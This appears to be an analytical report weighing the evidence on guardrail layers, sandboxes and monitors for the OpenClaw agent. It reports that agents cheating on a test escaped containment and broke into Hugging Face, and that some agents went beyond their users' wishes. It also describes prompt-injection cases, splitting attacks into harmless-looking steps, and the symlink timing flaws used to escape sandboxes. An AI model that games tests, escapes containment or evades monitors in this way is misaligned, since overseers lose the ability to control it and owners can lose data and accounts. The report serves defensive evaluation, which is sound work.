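*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, March 2026) introduces a layer that checks each tool call before OpenClaw runs it. The layer lets through allowlisted commands, such as those that list files. It examines the rest for disguised intent, compares them with 35 patterns typical of attacks, checks whether risky tools are running inside a sandbox, and then gives each call a risk level. Under the strict setting used in the tests, a person must approve any call of medium risk or above, and the layer refuses requests that nobody answers in time.

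The team ran 47 attack scenarios with six models, allowing up to three conversation turns in each. The table counts an attack as stopped if either the model or the layer stopped it.

| Model | Stopped without the layer | Stopped with the layer | Extra attacks stopped, out of those that had got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 (83.0%) | 43 (91.5%) | 4 of 8 |
| Qwen3 Max | 32 (68.1%) | 34 (72.3%) | 2 of 15 |
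| GPT-5.3 Codex | 23 (48.9%) | 31 (65.9%) | 8 of 24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13 (27.7%) | 15 (31.9%) | 2 of 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 (23.4%) | 12 (25.5%) | 1 of 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 (17.0%) | 9 (19.1%) | 1 of 39 |

Across all six models, the layer stopped 18 of the 156 attacks that succeeded without it, or about 12%. The choice of model mattered much more. Replacing DeepSeek with Claude stopped 31 more attacks, while adding the layer stopped at most eight on any one model.

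The tiny gains with the weaker models are odd because the patterns apply to commands, so a rule that catches a GPT command for gaining administrator rights should also catch one from DeepSeek. The models may have written their commands differently. GPT also responded differently to one scenario in the two runs, so some of its eight extra blocks may be due to chance.

On average, OpenClaw stopped 61% of attempts to steal credentials or data but only 17% of sandbox escapes. The second figure comes from only 18 attempts, three scenarios run on each of six models. The "sandbox" was a folder where the agent was supposed to work, with no operating-system barrier around it, and one of the escapes consisted of reading a system log. The result shows that models don't reliably treat a folder as a boundary, but it has no bearing on Docker or OpenShell. Shan and colleagues recommend containers or virtual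 machines.

Only one scenario tested indirect prompt injection. The user asked for a summary of a file with hidden instructions to collect the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords, and send them to an attacker. Claude and Qwen refused, but Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek followed the instructions whether the layer was on or off. The layer also checked each tool call separately, so it missed attacks split into harmless-looking steps.

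Shan and colleagues left tests with real human operators to future work, so their rates measure how often the software intervened, not how well people would answer its requests.

### ClawKeeper

*ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines three kinds of protection for OpenClaw. Skills add written safety rules to the model's context. A plug-in checks OpenClaw's settings, logs its activity and detects changes to important files. The Watcher is a second OpenClaw agent that only monitors the first. It receives the conversation and tool calls as they happen and can stop the first agent or make it ask the owner for confirmation.

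The team tested ClawKeeper on 140 attacks, 20 in each of seven categories, with GLM-5 as the model. Two people read the record of each attack and judged whether the defence had blocked it without disrupting legitimate work. ClawKeeper succeeded in 123 of the 140 cases, or 88%. It scored 18 out of 20 each for prompt injection, dangerous commands, tampering with settings files and malicious skills, and 17 out of 20 each for leaked credentials, attempts to gain higher privileges and insecure configurations. Seven other open-source add-ons scored between 45% and 70% in the categories they covered, and each covered at most three.

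Liu and colleagues didn't report how OpenClaw did on the 140 attacks without any add-on. GLM-5 may have refused many of them by itself, since models in the human-approval study stopped anywhere from 17% to 83% of attacks unaided. ClawKeeper's 88% could therefore be a large improvement or a modest one. Liu and colleagues also assembled the attacks and chose the seven categories, and their own product is the only one compared that covers them all. Each category has 20 attacks, so a score of 18 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

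The main test of ClawKeeper gives one combined result for its skills, plug-in and Watcher. The evidence for each part comes mostly from case studies, two for the skills and three each for the plug-in and the Watcher. These show that the features can work, but not how often they do. In the clearest before-and-after example, OpenClaw printed a file of meeting notes that included a GitHub password. With ClawKeeper installed, OpenClaw showed the notes but withheld the password. The plug-in did this by adding rules to AGENTS.md, but a manipulated model could ignore those rules. In a Watcher example, the agent decoded a disguised command, and the Watcher paused it to ask the user before the command ran.

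The Watcher's one numerical result comes from a simulation, in which its success rate rose from about 90% to 95% as it processed 100 new attacks and updated its notes. The new attacks came from the same seven categories, so the result is weak evidence that the Watcher would improve against unfamiliar kinds.

*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) sets out a way to separate the contributions of combined defences. Researchers run identical attacks on the original system and on hardened versions, then compare the effect of two defences together with their effects alone:

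Synergy(a, b) = ΔA(a+b) − (ΔA(a) + ΔA(b))

Here ΔA is the reduction in attack surface that a defence produces. Positive synergy means the two defences complement each other, and negative synergy means they overlap. The same arithmetic works for attack success rates. If written rules alone cut the rate by 30 percentage points, a monitor alone by 40, and both together by 50, the synergy would be −20. An owner might reasonably decide that the written rules were not worth adding to the monitor. ClawKeeper's published results don't allow this calculation.

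The Watcher runs as a separate agent, so an attacker would find it harder to remove than a skill. But like Cisco's DefenseClaw, it depends on a plug-in inside OpenClaw for its information. It is also a language model that reads text an attacker may have written. Liu and colleagues report no attacks on the Watcher itself.

### NemoClaw and the other vendor products

Niu and colleagues ran the most informative test of a large vendor's product. They tried their 406 attack tasks on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, a streamlined OpenClaw variant with its own defences. The team is mostly independent of NVIDIA, although one author lists NVIDIA as an affiliation. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

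| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |
| Average | 53.5% | 51.7% | 34.9% |

NemoClaw's average was less than two points below OpenClaw's. With about 2,000 attempts on each platform, a gap that small could easily be chance.

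The experiment hardly tested NemoClaw's main protection, although the results look bad for it. The fake credentials were in the agent's workspace, where the agent had to read files to do its job, and a leak could count even if it only reached a log. Niu and colleagues also replaced Google's online services with a simulated version on the test machine. An egress policy can't block leaks that stay on the machine. A malicious script could also count as a successful attack once it ran, even if a network rule would have stopped it from uploading anything.

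The protection Niu and colleagues credit to NemoClaw is that the gateway and the program that runs tools used different user accounts. They conclude that this separation adds little, and their results support that conclusion. NVIDIA's later documentation describes the gateway and the agent as sharing an account, so current versions may lack even this separation. They tested NemoClaw 2026.3.11, from the month of its launch, whereas *Airlock* (2026) describes a November version of OpenShell in which a separate supervisor opens every outside connection.

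SeClaw did much better, partly because it offers fewer features. It doesn't load plug-ins bundled with skills, which made all 20 malicious plug-in attacks impossible, but owners who rely on such plug-ins would lose them. Its smaller set of configuration options ruled out six more attacks.

Some of SeClaw's active defences did little to stop attacks. Its memory checks lowered the success rate of the relevant attacks by about one percentage point, and its filter for incoming text lowered it by six. Qu and colleagues had given SeClaw partial credit for all four of their security properties after reading its design, but a defence rated as partial can evidently provide almost no protection.

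SeClaw made some results worse with Gemini 3.1 Pro, raising the rate of successful prompt injections from 58% to 71%. Niu and colleagues attribute this to SeClaw's notification system, which requires the model to fill in a form with a message field. Gemini put the credentials in that field, whereas on OpenClaw it had written free text and left them out. A layer that helps one model can therefore make another less secure, and a test with a single model, like ClawKeeper's, would not reveal this.

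There is less evidence about the other products. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) presents another sandbox for coding agents and calls OpenShell its closest peer, but leaves a systematic comparison to future work. No academic team outside Cisco appears to have tested DefenseClaw, although a security company may have. A fairer test of NemoClaw would use its standard network policy, let the agent contact a real outside server, and count how many stolen files reached that server.

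### The Claw Chain flaws

Two of the four flaws described in Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) were in the code that connects OpenClaw to OpenShell. According to Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*, the company reported all four privately on 22 April 2026, and the maintainers merged the fixes by the next day. Version 2026.4.22 contains the fixes.

| Flaw | What went wrong | What an attacker could do |
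|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44112 | OpenClaw checked a file's location, then wrote to it in a separate step | Write to files outside the sandbox |
| CVE-2026-44113 | OpenClaw made the same mistake when reading files | Read files outside the sandbox |
| CVE-2026-44118 | OpenClaw accepted a program's own claim to be acting for the owner | Change security settings and schedule tasks |
| CVE-2026-44115 | The command check missed a way in which the shell inserts stored values into text | Obtain keys and passwords available to OpenClaw |

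The first two are timing errors. A program checks that a file is inside the permitted folder and opens it a moment later. In between, an attacker replaces the file with a symbolic link, a pointer to a file somewhere else, and the program follows the link out of the folder. Programmers prevent this by having the program confirm that the file it opens is the one it checked, and by having it refuse suspicious links.

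The records indicate that CVE-2026-44112 was a flaw in OpenClaw's code, not NVIDIA's, although Cyera describes it as a flaw "in OpenShell". OSV's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026) lists only the OpenClaw package as affected, and the fix changes OpenClaw's code. The fault was in what the advisory calls the "OpenShell FS bridge", the part of OpenClaw that handles files for an OpenShell sandbox. OSV's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* lists the same package for the reading flaw. The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* also places the problem in OpenClaw's OpenShell backend.

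Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-27155 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) describes a similar, earlier flaw from March in which OpenClaw checked a file's destination but could create a temporary copy outside the permitted folder.

Owners were exposed no matter whose code failed, though knowing whose it was matters for fixing the flaw. A sandbox can work correctly and still fail to protect the host if software outside it handles files unsafely. Owners who ran OpenClaw's gateway outside OpenShell were probably most at risk. NemoClaw runs the gateway inside the sandbox, so the same flaw should have given an attacker less access.

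The severity ratings for CVE-2026-44112 range from medium to critical. Cyera rates it 9.6 out of 10, while the advisory lists 5.3 on one version of the standard scale and 6.0 on a newer one. OSV's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026) lists 8.4 on the newer scale. The 6.0 rating is based on a difficult attack with no harm beyond the vulnerable system, while the 8.4 rating is based on an easy attack with serious harm elsewhere. The attack depends on timing, so it is probably not easy. But the 6.0 rating still seems too low, because it leaves out harm outside the sandbox, which a sandbox is meant to prevent.

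To use the first three flaws, an attacker had to get code running inside the sandbox, for example through a prompt injection or a malicious plug-in. Cyera explains that all three worked from that starting point, so they were more like separate ways out of the sandbox than steps in a chain. The fourth affected only owners who used the optional command allowlist. Cyera describes what attackers could have done but names no victims.

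### How people answer approval prompts

When an agent tries to contact a new site, OpenShell asks a person whether to allow it. The best data on how people handle such requests come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code, not OpenClaw. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

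Most of the requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they seem to pay more attention when asked about a whole task than about one command.

Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

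The company ran the same commands through auto mode, which it had launched as a preview on 24 March, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode uses an AI classifier to approve or block actions in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six that it had allowed.

The testers were not risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than owners would be. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. Even if owners caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still approve most of them. Showing fewer prompts would help only a little, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when fresh.

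Many people avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Microsoft found that most OpenClaw users set approval to "allow always", which suggests that they behave in much the same way.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

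### Blocked work, delay and upkeep

People will soon turn off a check that blocks too much legitimate work. Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. A fast first stage, designed to be cautious, blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls. A slower second stage reviewed those decisions and reduced the figure to 0.4%.

However, on a set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the first stage alone missed 6.6%, while both stages together missed 17%. The set is small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the trade-off is clear. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

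Even a low error rate becomes noticeable over a long task. If each action had an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, a session with 100 actions would have about a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block. Auto mode limits the disruption by telling Claude why an action was blocked and letting it try another approach. It asks a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

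Automatic checks add little delay. The pattern matching in the human-approval study took less than 50 milliseconds per tool call, while the models typically took two to five seconds per turn. Waiting for a person to approve a call can take far longer, especially if the agent works overnight. Running ClawKeeper's Watcher on the owner's machine takes about as much computing power as a second OpenClaw, and running it in the cloud sends the agent's session data to another server.

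Anthropic calls its own sandbox safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need access to the network or the host machine break the isolation.

Researchers have measured disruption to ordinary work less carefully than attacks. Shan and colleagues didn't test how much ordinary work their layer interrupted. ClawKeeper's reviewers considered legitimate functions when they judged each attack, but Liu and colleagues report no separate test on everyday tasks. *Permission Denied* (2026) offers a better method for coding agents. It tests them under strict limits on files, privileges and network access, including an allowlist of 205 domains. Before each agent starts, automatic probes check that forbidden operations fail and permitted ones still work. If a required probe fails, the researchers discard the attempt so that they don't blame the agent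 for a broken sandbox.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Shan, Liu, Niu and their colleagues all used attacks written before the test began. A real attacker can study a defence and change the attack until it works. This is especially easy when the defence is open source, as the human-approval layer and ClawKeeper are. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that new variations can get past their patterns and cite earlier research in which adaptive attacks broke defences against prompt injection.

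Teams that test their own defences also tend to write the kinds of attacks they designed those defences to stop, even when they are trying to be fair. Outside testers help, particularly if they keep some attacks secret.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's auto mode in a two-week pilot. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened auto mode, and then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is good evidence that the improvement extends beyond the examples Anthropic saw. An attacker who spent another two weeks on the new version might still find ways through.

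Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test indirect prompt injection in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 137 attacks (19.03%) succeeded when the agent had full access, and 42 (5.83%) succeeded when Codex reviewed its actions automatically. This is one of the clearest measurements of what an added check can do. With Anthropic's newest models, the extra safeguards could make little difference, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded without them. None succeeded with auto mode.

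The comparison between the two companies should be treated with caution because Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the results. Attacks developed against each tested model would probably have worked more often.

Repeated attempts also threaten filters more than network rules. A filter that misses even a small share of attacks will probably let one through if the attacker keeps trying new variations. A network rule stops an agent from reaching a blocked address however many times it tries, so the attacker needs a permitted service that can carry the data or a flaw like those in Claw Chain. A success rate measured on a fixed set of attacks gives little idea of how hard either is to find.

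## Whether incidents have fallen in deployed systems

The evidence so far is far from enough to show whether people who run a guardrail layer lose fewer files, passwords and accounts than people who don't, which is what owners mainly want to know. Attack tests can't show this. That would require counting incidents per installation over a fixed period, for owners with a layer and for similar owners without one.

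### What a proper comparison would need

To find out whether OpenShell reduces incidents, researchers would first have to define an incident, for instance as a confirmed loss of data, money or control of an account. They would also have to count every installation, including those where nothing went wrong, and look equally hard for incidents in installations with and without OpenShell. Looking equally hard is difficult because OpenShell keeps a log, which may reveal a theft that an owner without one would never notice. OpenShell could therefore prevent some incidents and still appear to increase them.

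A study of whether guardrail layers reduce incidents would have to be large. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of unprotected installations had a serious incident each year and a guardrail layer cut that to 0.5%. The study would need to follow about 4,700 installations in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large vendor could manage that if its customers agreed to share their records. OpenShell's logs stay with whoever runs its gateway, so NVIDIA may never learn of most incidents unless customers share the logs.

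Public records of incidents and flaws aren't designed to measure incident rates. The OECD's database lists reported events, such as Summer Yue's deleted inbox, but doesn't count the agents that ran without trouble. CISA's February assessment recorded no real attacks using the malicious-link flaw, but it doesn't give a rate either. Insurers could provide better evidence because they can ask customers which controls they use and compare the answers with later claims. Their data would cover companies better than home users and would miss losses too small to claim for.

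### A survey of companies with broad and narrow permissions

The closest thing to a with-and-without comparison is a study from Teleport, which sells tools for controlling access to computer systems. InfoQ (2026) reports that the study drew on interviews in December 2025 with 205 security chiefs, security architects and platform leaders at organisations with 500 to 10,000 employees. Of those interviewed, 59% said they had experienced or strongly suspected an AI-related security incident.

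Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports an incident rate of 76% at organisations that gave AI systems more access than they needed and 17% at those that limited access to what the work required. If these two groups made up the whole sample, the overall rate of 59% implies about 145 organisations in the first group and 60 in the second. Only about ten organisations in the second group would then have had an incident, but the gap between the groups is still too wide to be chance.

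Teleport concludes that limiting access "can reduce AI-related incident rates by up to 4.5x", but its survey shows only a correlation. The survey also found an incident rate of 72% among organisations that were confident in their AI deployments and 33% among the rest, possibly because confident organisations use more AI and so have more chances for something to go wrong. The same may be true of organisations that grant broad access. Some respondents may also have decided that their systems had too much access only after an incident.

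The survey also counts each organisation once, however many AI systems it runs, and it covers AI systems in general. It took place before NVIDIA and Cisco released their products. BriefGlance's *Teleport Report* says that only 3% of the enterprises used automated controls to govern AI behaviour, which would be about six of the 205, far too few for a useful comparison. The survey is still a modest reason to expect that limiting an agent's access helps, and limiting access is most of what OpenShell does.

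### How OpenAI runs its own agents

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI*, an account of how it runs agents that keep working over long periods. It combines five kinds of control:

- trusted control-plane services, which manage agents from outside
- Codex's sandbox
- auto-review, in which a second agent checks risky actions
- agent identity, which lets other systems tell which agent is acting
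- observability, meaning records that let people reconstruct what an agent did

With so many controls working together, even a very low number of incidents wouldn't show which of them deserved the credit.

In April, OpenAI released figures for auto-review, in which a reviewer checks an action when an agent tries to act outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

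These figures show that auto-review rarely interrupts people, but they don't measure how often incidents occur. Trębacz and colleagues don't say whether the seven refused actions would have done any harm, or whether any of the 713 approved ones did. The reviewer also never checks what happens inside the sandbox, where an agent can still delete files in its project folder.

The team measured safety on invented cases because OpenAI's own traffic contained too few dangerous ones. The reviewer refused 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2% when the team included destructive deletions and data tampering, although the team considered most of the missed cases not serious enough to block. The reviewer also refused 90.3% of cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. Deliberate attempts to mislead the reviewer,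 by people and automated tools, sometimes succeeded, and OpenAI warns users not to treat it as a guarantee of security. With so few dangerous actions in its own traffic, OpenAI would probably struggle to measure a fall in actual incidents there.

OpenAI also has advantages that someone running OpenClaw at home lacks. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that administrators set some rules for coding agents that employees cannot override. The agents may contact expected sites, need approval for unfamiliar ones, and cannot reach some, such as Pastebin, where anyone can post text. When they search the web, they read copies of pages that OpenAI has stored. If security software on an employee's computer reports something unusual, an AI agent examines the original request, the approvals and the network log, then sends its analysis to the security team.

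At home, one person writes the rules, grants the exceptions and is responsible for reading the logs, which may go unread. Even at OpenAI, people loosened the rules they controlled. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users let the agent run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox, which permits almost anything because Python is a general programming language. Home users have the same temptation and no administrator to limit them, so a good record at OpenAI would be weak evidence of how they would fare with the same software.

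### NVIDIA's claim about the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents that were trying to cheat on an internal test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data.

When NVIDIA launched its Open Agent Safety Platform in September, Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice president, said that "from what we know" it "could have stopped the breach if it was being used in frontier labs" early on, when they evaluate models (Reuters, *Nvidia releases AI safety software*, 2026). Reuters' own summary makes the stronger claim that the tools "would have stopped" the hack.

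Boitano's version is plausible. The agents had to connect to systems outside their test environment, and OpenShell blocks connections that its policy doesn't allow. Sentry, the separate hardware monitor, could have cut the agents off from their model. NVIDIA also says its tools can detect an agent that creates sub-agents to get around a block, which might have helped against an attack by thousands of coordinated agents.

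But the claim assumes that OpenShell would have held against the same agents, which had found a way out of OpenAI's restricted environment. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) quotes one of the outside investigators, Ajeya Cotra of the AI testing organisation METR, as saying that a focus solely on securing test environments is a "losing battle". Cotra expects agents to be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, to try their hardest to find holes. She wants developers to work on why the agents wanted to cheat at all. Her argument is about containment in general, and NVIDIA's platform might well have stopped this breach but failed against a later model.

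It is also unclear exactly what the platform would have had to stop. Cotra and two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI reviewing more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack. They focused on 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen agents breaking out of test environments as early as May.

The result would also have depended on the security policy. Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, calls the platform a "step in the right direction" but asks what a good policy would be (quoted in a longer version of the Associated Press story on the launch; Chan and D'Innocenzio, 2026). A laboratory might have let its agents reach a service they needed for the test and then found that they could escape through it.

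NVIDIA could test its claim by putting similar agents through the same evaluation many times, with and without the platform, and letting them attack a copy of Hugging Face's systems. It is well placed to do this because it has since bought Hugging Face for about $13 billion, though the purchase also gives it another commercial interest in the result. The test would measure how often the platform stopped the attacks, whereas Boitano's statement is an informed opinion about an event that can't be repeated. Even a good result would apply mainly to laboratories that test powerful models in data centres, and would show little about how well the platform protects an OpenClaw owner who installs a fake skill on a laptop.

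### How many agents have a guardrail layer

More than 100 companies were using NVIDIA's platform at its launch, including Microsoft, Perplexity, Accenture and JPMorgan Chase, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026). Reuters mentions dozens of partners, including Anthropic, and TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026) names Anthropic, Microsoft, Cisco and Dell as supporters. The users, partners and supporters may be different groups, since a partner can sell a compatible product without running its own agents inside OpenShell.

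Even an accurate list of adopters wouldn't show how many agents OpenShell restricts. Many of those agents are probably coding agents such as Codex or Claude Code, so the number of protected OpenClaw installations could be much smaller.

Download totals have similar problems. Automated systems often fetch the same package many times, while a company may download it once and install it on every server. Calculating the share of OpenClaw installations with a guardrail layer also requires the total number of installations, which internet scans can't supply.

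Companies may not know how many agents use their data. ClawBeat's *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), a summary of an article in The Hacker News, describes employees connecting personal assistants to work systems, often without the IT department's approval. They can do this by granting the assistant access to a cloud account, saving a password in a browser it controls, or giving it a personal access key. ClawBeat doesn't estimate how common this is. Even if a company runs every agent it knows about inside OpenShell, unprotected agents could still read its email.

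### How far a layer could lower the total

Even a good product can't greatly reduce the total number of incidents if few people use it. A rough formula is:

fall in incidents ≈ adoption × share of incidents addressed × effectiveness

Adoption is the share of installations with a guardrail layer. The second factor is the share of incidents the layer is designed to prevent, and effectiveness is the share of those it actually prevents. If 10% of installations had a layer designed to prevent 60% of incidents, and it stopped 80% of those, incidents would fall by 10% × 60% × 80%, or 4.8%. The table varies one number at a time, and all of the numbers are invented.

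| Example | Adoption | Share addressed | Effectiveness | Fall in incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 60% | 80% | 4.8% |
| The layer never fails at what it addresses | 10% | 60% | 100% | 6% |
| Half of all installations have it | 50% | 60% | 80% | 24% |
| Most incidents are of a kind it doesn't address | 10% | 20% | 80% | 1.6% |

At 10% adoption, even a perfect guardrail layer would prevent few additional incidents, so getting it to many more owners would help much more. The layer could well address less than 60% of incidents, since a sandbox around the agent wouldn't have stopped most of the ClawHavoc attacks.

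Laboratory results can replace some of these guesses. The human-approval layer that Shan and colleagues tested stopped about 12% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. That figure combines the last two factors, so at 10% adoption incidents would fall by about 1.2%. This assumes that real incidents resemble the attacks in the test, which is doubtful.

A fall of 4.8% would also be hard to detect. If there were 1,000 incidents in one year, 952 would be expected the next, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of 48, even if every victim reported what happened. Growth in installations could hide the fall too. If the number of installations rose by 20% over the same year, there would be about 1,142 incidents, so the total would rise although each installation had become safer on average.

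### Careful owners and changing software

The formula assumes that owners who install a layer would otherwise have had an average number of incidents, but they may well have had fewer. 1Password, which makes a password manager, describes a customer who installed OpenClaw on a main laptop, became alarmed by how much it could access, and moved it to a separate Mac mini. The customer gave the agent its own email address and 1Password account, as if it were a new employee. Someone that cautious is more likely than most to install OpenShell, and would probably have few incidents without it.

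In a simple comparison of systems with and without a guardrail layer, the effect of the owners' caution would look like an effect of the layer. Suppose careful owners have a 1% chance of an incident each year and other owners have a 5% chance, whether or not they use a layer. If all the careful owners install one and no one else does, the incident rate will be 80% lower in systems with a layer, even though the layer has no effect.

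The opposite error is also possible, where a useful layer looks worthless. The first companies to buy one may be those with the most agents or the most valuable data, and attackers may try harder to reach them. A company could avoid both errors by randomly choosing which of its agents get the layer first and comparing them with the rest for a few months. Getting many home users to accept a random choice would be harder.

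Comparing the same owners before and after they install a layer avoids some of these problems, but OpenClaw keeps changing. The project has fixed hundreds of flaws, and its registry now scans skills. OpenClaw also made Codex's software the default way to run OpenAI's models. According to OpenClaw, approval requests can now go through Codex's reviewer under some settings, including auto-review where it is available. An owner who installs NemoClaw and updates OpenClaw in the same month could therefore gain a new automatic check from the update. New models may also refuse more attacks.

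The timing of ClawHavoc could be especially misleading. ClawHub's operators were already removing the fake skills when NVIDIA released NemoClaw in March, so infections from those skills might have fallen steeply after the release with almost no contribution from NVIDIA's software.

Researchers could reduce this problem by following owners without a layer over the same months. For example, if the yearly incident rate fell from 4% to 2% among owners who installed a layer and from 4% to 2.5% among those who didn't, researchers could attribute only half a percentage point of the drop to the layer. Even that might overstate its effect, because people who install a layer are probably also quicker to install updates.
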